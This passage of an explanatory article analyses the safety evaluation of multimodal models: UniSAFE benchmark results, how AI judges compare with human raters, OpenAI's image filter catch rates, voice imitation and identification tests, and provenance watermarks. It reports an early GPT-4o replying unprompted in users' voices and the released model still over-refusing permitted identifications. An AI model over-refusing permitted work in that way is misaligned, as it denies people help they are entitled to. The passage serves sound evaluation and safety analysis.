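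Most open models show the opposite pattern. Their average unsafe rate for composition was 27.6%, compared with 39.2% for the two commercial systems. The team suspects these models often fail to understand complicated requests and generate something arbitrary, which is usually harmless. If so, they may become less safe as they get better at editing.

The comparison between images and text is much less controlled, because the two groups of tasks have different targets and cover different harms. Only the text tasks include cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm, and only the image tasks include copyright and the use of someone's likeness. A fairer comparison would use only the thirteen subcategories that appear in both groups, with matched targets.

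The judges add another difficulty. Three people also rated a subset of the outputs from 0 for a refusal and 1 for a harmless answer up to 3 for high risk. The team reports a correlation of 0.96 between their ratings and the judges', but a judge that consistently underrates risky text could still correlate well. Averaging the published ratings for each group of tasks gives this picture:

| System | Images, AI judges | Text, AI judges | Images, people | Text, people |
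|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| Qwen-Image and Qwen2.5-VL | 1.97 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

People and AI judges gave images nearly the same risk ratings, but people rated text as riskier than the judges did. In the human ratings, the gap between images and text disappears for the Qwen models, nearly disappears for Gemini and shrinks by more than a third for GPT-5. The finding that image output is consistently less safe than text therefore seems well supported only for GPT-5.

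The wording of the text tasks may also have raised the unsafe rates for text. The tasks used innocent-sounding instructions, such as translating or summarizing something, which probably set off fewer refusals than openly harmful requests would.

### A refusal, a filter or a failure to understand

Show-o never gave an unsafe answer to words in an image. It apparently never refused either, since its average risk rating on that task was 1.00, on a scale where a refusal counts as 0 and a harmless answer as 1. It may have been unable to read the words.

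To separate safe behaviour from inability, the team added a self-awareness score. For each output $j$, let $R_j$ be 1 if the external judge calls it unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let $S_j$ be the model's own verdict on the same output. The score is the share of outputs on which the two agree:

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[R_j = S_j] .$$

Most of the best-known models scored around 60%. GPT-5 had the lowest average risk but also a low self-awareness score. The team interprets this as a trade-off between behaving safely and recognizing unsafe output.

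The score is a poor test of whether a model understood the words in an image. A model that can't read them, writes something irrelevant and then calls its answer safe would score 100%. The score also depends on how often a model produces unsafe outputs. GPT-5's average unsafe rate over the seven tasks is about 21%, so it could score 79% by calling everything safe. Any lower score means that it called some harmless outputs unsafe, perhaps because it was judging the request instead of the result. Asking the model to transcribe the words would test its understanding more directly. Pan and colleagues used a similar check in Omni-SafetyBench.

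Some models' lack of ability also complicates the claim that more capable models are less safe. Across four models, the team reports a correlation of 0.53 between scores on GenEval, the test of image generation, and unsafe rates for images. With so few models, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, almost half the time. The correlation is stronger for text but depends heavily on Show-o, which scored 27.4% on MMMU, a mostly multiple-choice test where guessing gets about a quarter right.

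GPT-5 and Gemini did refuse, either at the model level, where the model writes that it won't help, or at the system level, where the service returns an error or nothing at all. On text tasks, GPT-5's refusals were mostly model-level and Gemini's mostly system-level, but on image tasks both systems had only system-level refusals. The team thinks extra filters around image generation may explain this. If so, the image results reflect how each product was configured on the day of the test, and the company could make it safer or less safe without retraining the model.

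### What filters catch in newer image systems

OpenAI has since published results for its own filters. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, it let the model generate images from adversarial prompts and checked which of the violating ones each filter would have stopped. OpenAI tested an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons before it generates an image:

| Result | Instant | Thinking |
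|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The filters caught a smaller share of violating images in thinking mode, yet slightly fewer got through. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so there were fewer violating images to catch. Those that remained were presumably subtler. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter's catch rate will stay the same with a different model.

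OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a new check for malicious edits that considers the uploaded picture and the prompt together. This is the right kind of check for the mayor's envelope, since neither the picture nor the prompt needs to look suspicious alone. On adversarial prompts, the larger of the two new models showed a violating image 1.09% of the time and the smaller one 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences is statistically significant.

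These figures can't be compared with GPT-5's 26% to 35% on *UniSAFE*, because the prompts, policies and judges all differ. OpenAI doesn't report separate results for editing, composition and multi-turn editing, so the cards don't show whether those tasks are still riskier than a plain request. OpenAI also doesn't report how many harmless requests the filters block.

Even a low violation rate can produce many violating images when a model is widely used. OpenAI counts more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and its API, according to The Next Web. If one request in 10,000 were as adversarial as the test prompts, a violation rate of 1.09% would mean about 3,300 violating images a week.

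Video services need similar filters for more kinds of output. According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI runs prompts, output frames and audio transcripts through safety models. A transcript doesn't capture how a voice sounds, so it can't reveal that the voice imitates someone.

### When a model answers in the user's voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the best-known early account of voice imitation, reports that during testing the model on rare occasions replied in a voice like the user's without being asked. A possible explanation is that a single network predicts each next token from a sequence that already contains the user's voice, so more speech in that voice is a plausible continuation.

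OpenAI allowed only preset voices, created with voice actors, and trained the model on examples of good replies in those voices. A separate classifier compared the generated speech with the chosen voice and stopped the output if they didn't match. In internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English conversations were correct. False alarms cut off some harmless conversations, especially in other languages.

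Recognizing a voice can also do harm, for example by exposing an anonymous caller. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by voice, but still to name the speaker when the words reveal who it is, as with a famous line by Abraham Lincoln. The model was supposed to refuse questions about traits that can't be determined from a recording, such as intelligence, and to hedge its answers about traits that might be, such as accent.

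| Correct behaviour | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify someone by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identifies the speaker when allowed | 70% | 83% |
| Refuses or hedges correctly about traits | 60% | 84% |

The released model still refused to make about one in six of the identifications it should have made. It responded to harmful requests almost as safely in speech as in text, giving safe answers 93% of the time in audio and 95% in text. However, OpenAI used a program to read the test requests aloud and scored only the words of the replies. OpenAI also saw anecdotal signs that noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe.

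### What current voice cards report

GPT-Live, from July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run during the conversation and can redirect or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The user may still hear the start of a harmful reply before the system interrupts it.

The company compared GPT-Live-1 with the older Advanced Voice Mode on prompts from real conversations and on synthetic ones. Higher scores mean safer responses:

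| Category | Real prompts, old → new | Synthetic prompts, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |

OpenAI built the real-prompt tests around cases the older models had not handled ideally, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Emotional reliance is the only category in the table where the new model scored lower on real prompts, although the drop is not statistically significant. A voice that sounds human may encourage attachment more than text does. In early tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together."

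The new card gives less evidence on voice identity than the 2024 card. Internal and external testers tried to get GPT-Live to impersonate people and identify speakers. OpenAI reports that the model's behavior on voice cloning and impersonation complied with its policy by default, but gives no success rates for either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) adds that ChatGPT has nine preset voices and safeguards against imitating real people. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists newer cards for GPT-Live-1.1 and ChatGPT Images 2.6, so these results describe earlier versions.

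### Consent isn't in the recording

A list of approved voices works for an assistant that needs only nine, but it can't work for a model that people use to create new voices. *LongCat-Next* lists "customizable voice cloning" among the model's features, and its developers have released the model and its tokenizers for anyone to download. Someone losing their voice to illness could use cloning to preserve it, but a fraudster could also use cloning to impersonate that person in a call to their family.

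A cloned voice may sound identical whether or not the speaker agreed to the cloning, so no output classifier can determine consent from the audio. A service could ask for proof, for example by having the speaker read a random sentence aloud, but a fraudster could fake that recording with another cloning tool. Similarly, a classifier might recognize a mayor in an edited picture, but it can't determine from the pixels whether the mayor approved the edit.

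### Marking what a model made

Provenance marks record where a file came from, not whether it is harmful. OpenAI marks its images with metadata that follows C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, and with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind in the image itself. OpenAI says that metadata can hold more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive changes such as a screenshot. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that the company extended the watermark to audio in July 2026 and began expanding the work to text in the European Union in October.

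OpenAI's public checking tool accepts images, audio files and PDFs. The company says the tool finds a mark only if OpenAI's own products processed the file and the mark is still there. A picture from another developer's model, or one that has lost its marks, therefore gets the same result as a genuine photograph. Suppose half of a collection of doubtful pictures are AI-generated, and the tool detects marks on 40% of those. A picture without a detected mark would still have a 38% chance of being AI-generated.

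A mark can also appear on a picture that isn't meant to deceive, such as a real photograph that someone brightened with ChatGPT. The mark shows that someone used an AI tool on the file, but not what changed. OpenAI's system cards for its image and voice models don't report how often the marks survive cropping, compression or attempts to remove them, so it is hard to tell how well they work against someone who wants to hide a picture's origin.

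Open weights weaken most of these protections. A company can run a filter or add a watermark on its own servers, but someone who downloads a model can skip that step. *UniSAFE* found no sign of a working safety filter in any of the open models it tested. The lack of a filter could make a large difference for sexual images. On prompts designed to elicit them, OpenAI's filters blocked 89.1% of attempts with the larger Images 2.5 model, and the model generated a safe picture in only 10.4% of attempts.

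Developers can instead build protection into the files they release. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) proposes a safer image codebook and tests it on models including the Janus series and Emu3. Someone who downloads only the modified version would get this protection by default. But the original files for Emu3 and Janus are already public, so anyone can still use the old codebook.
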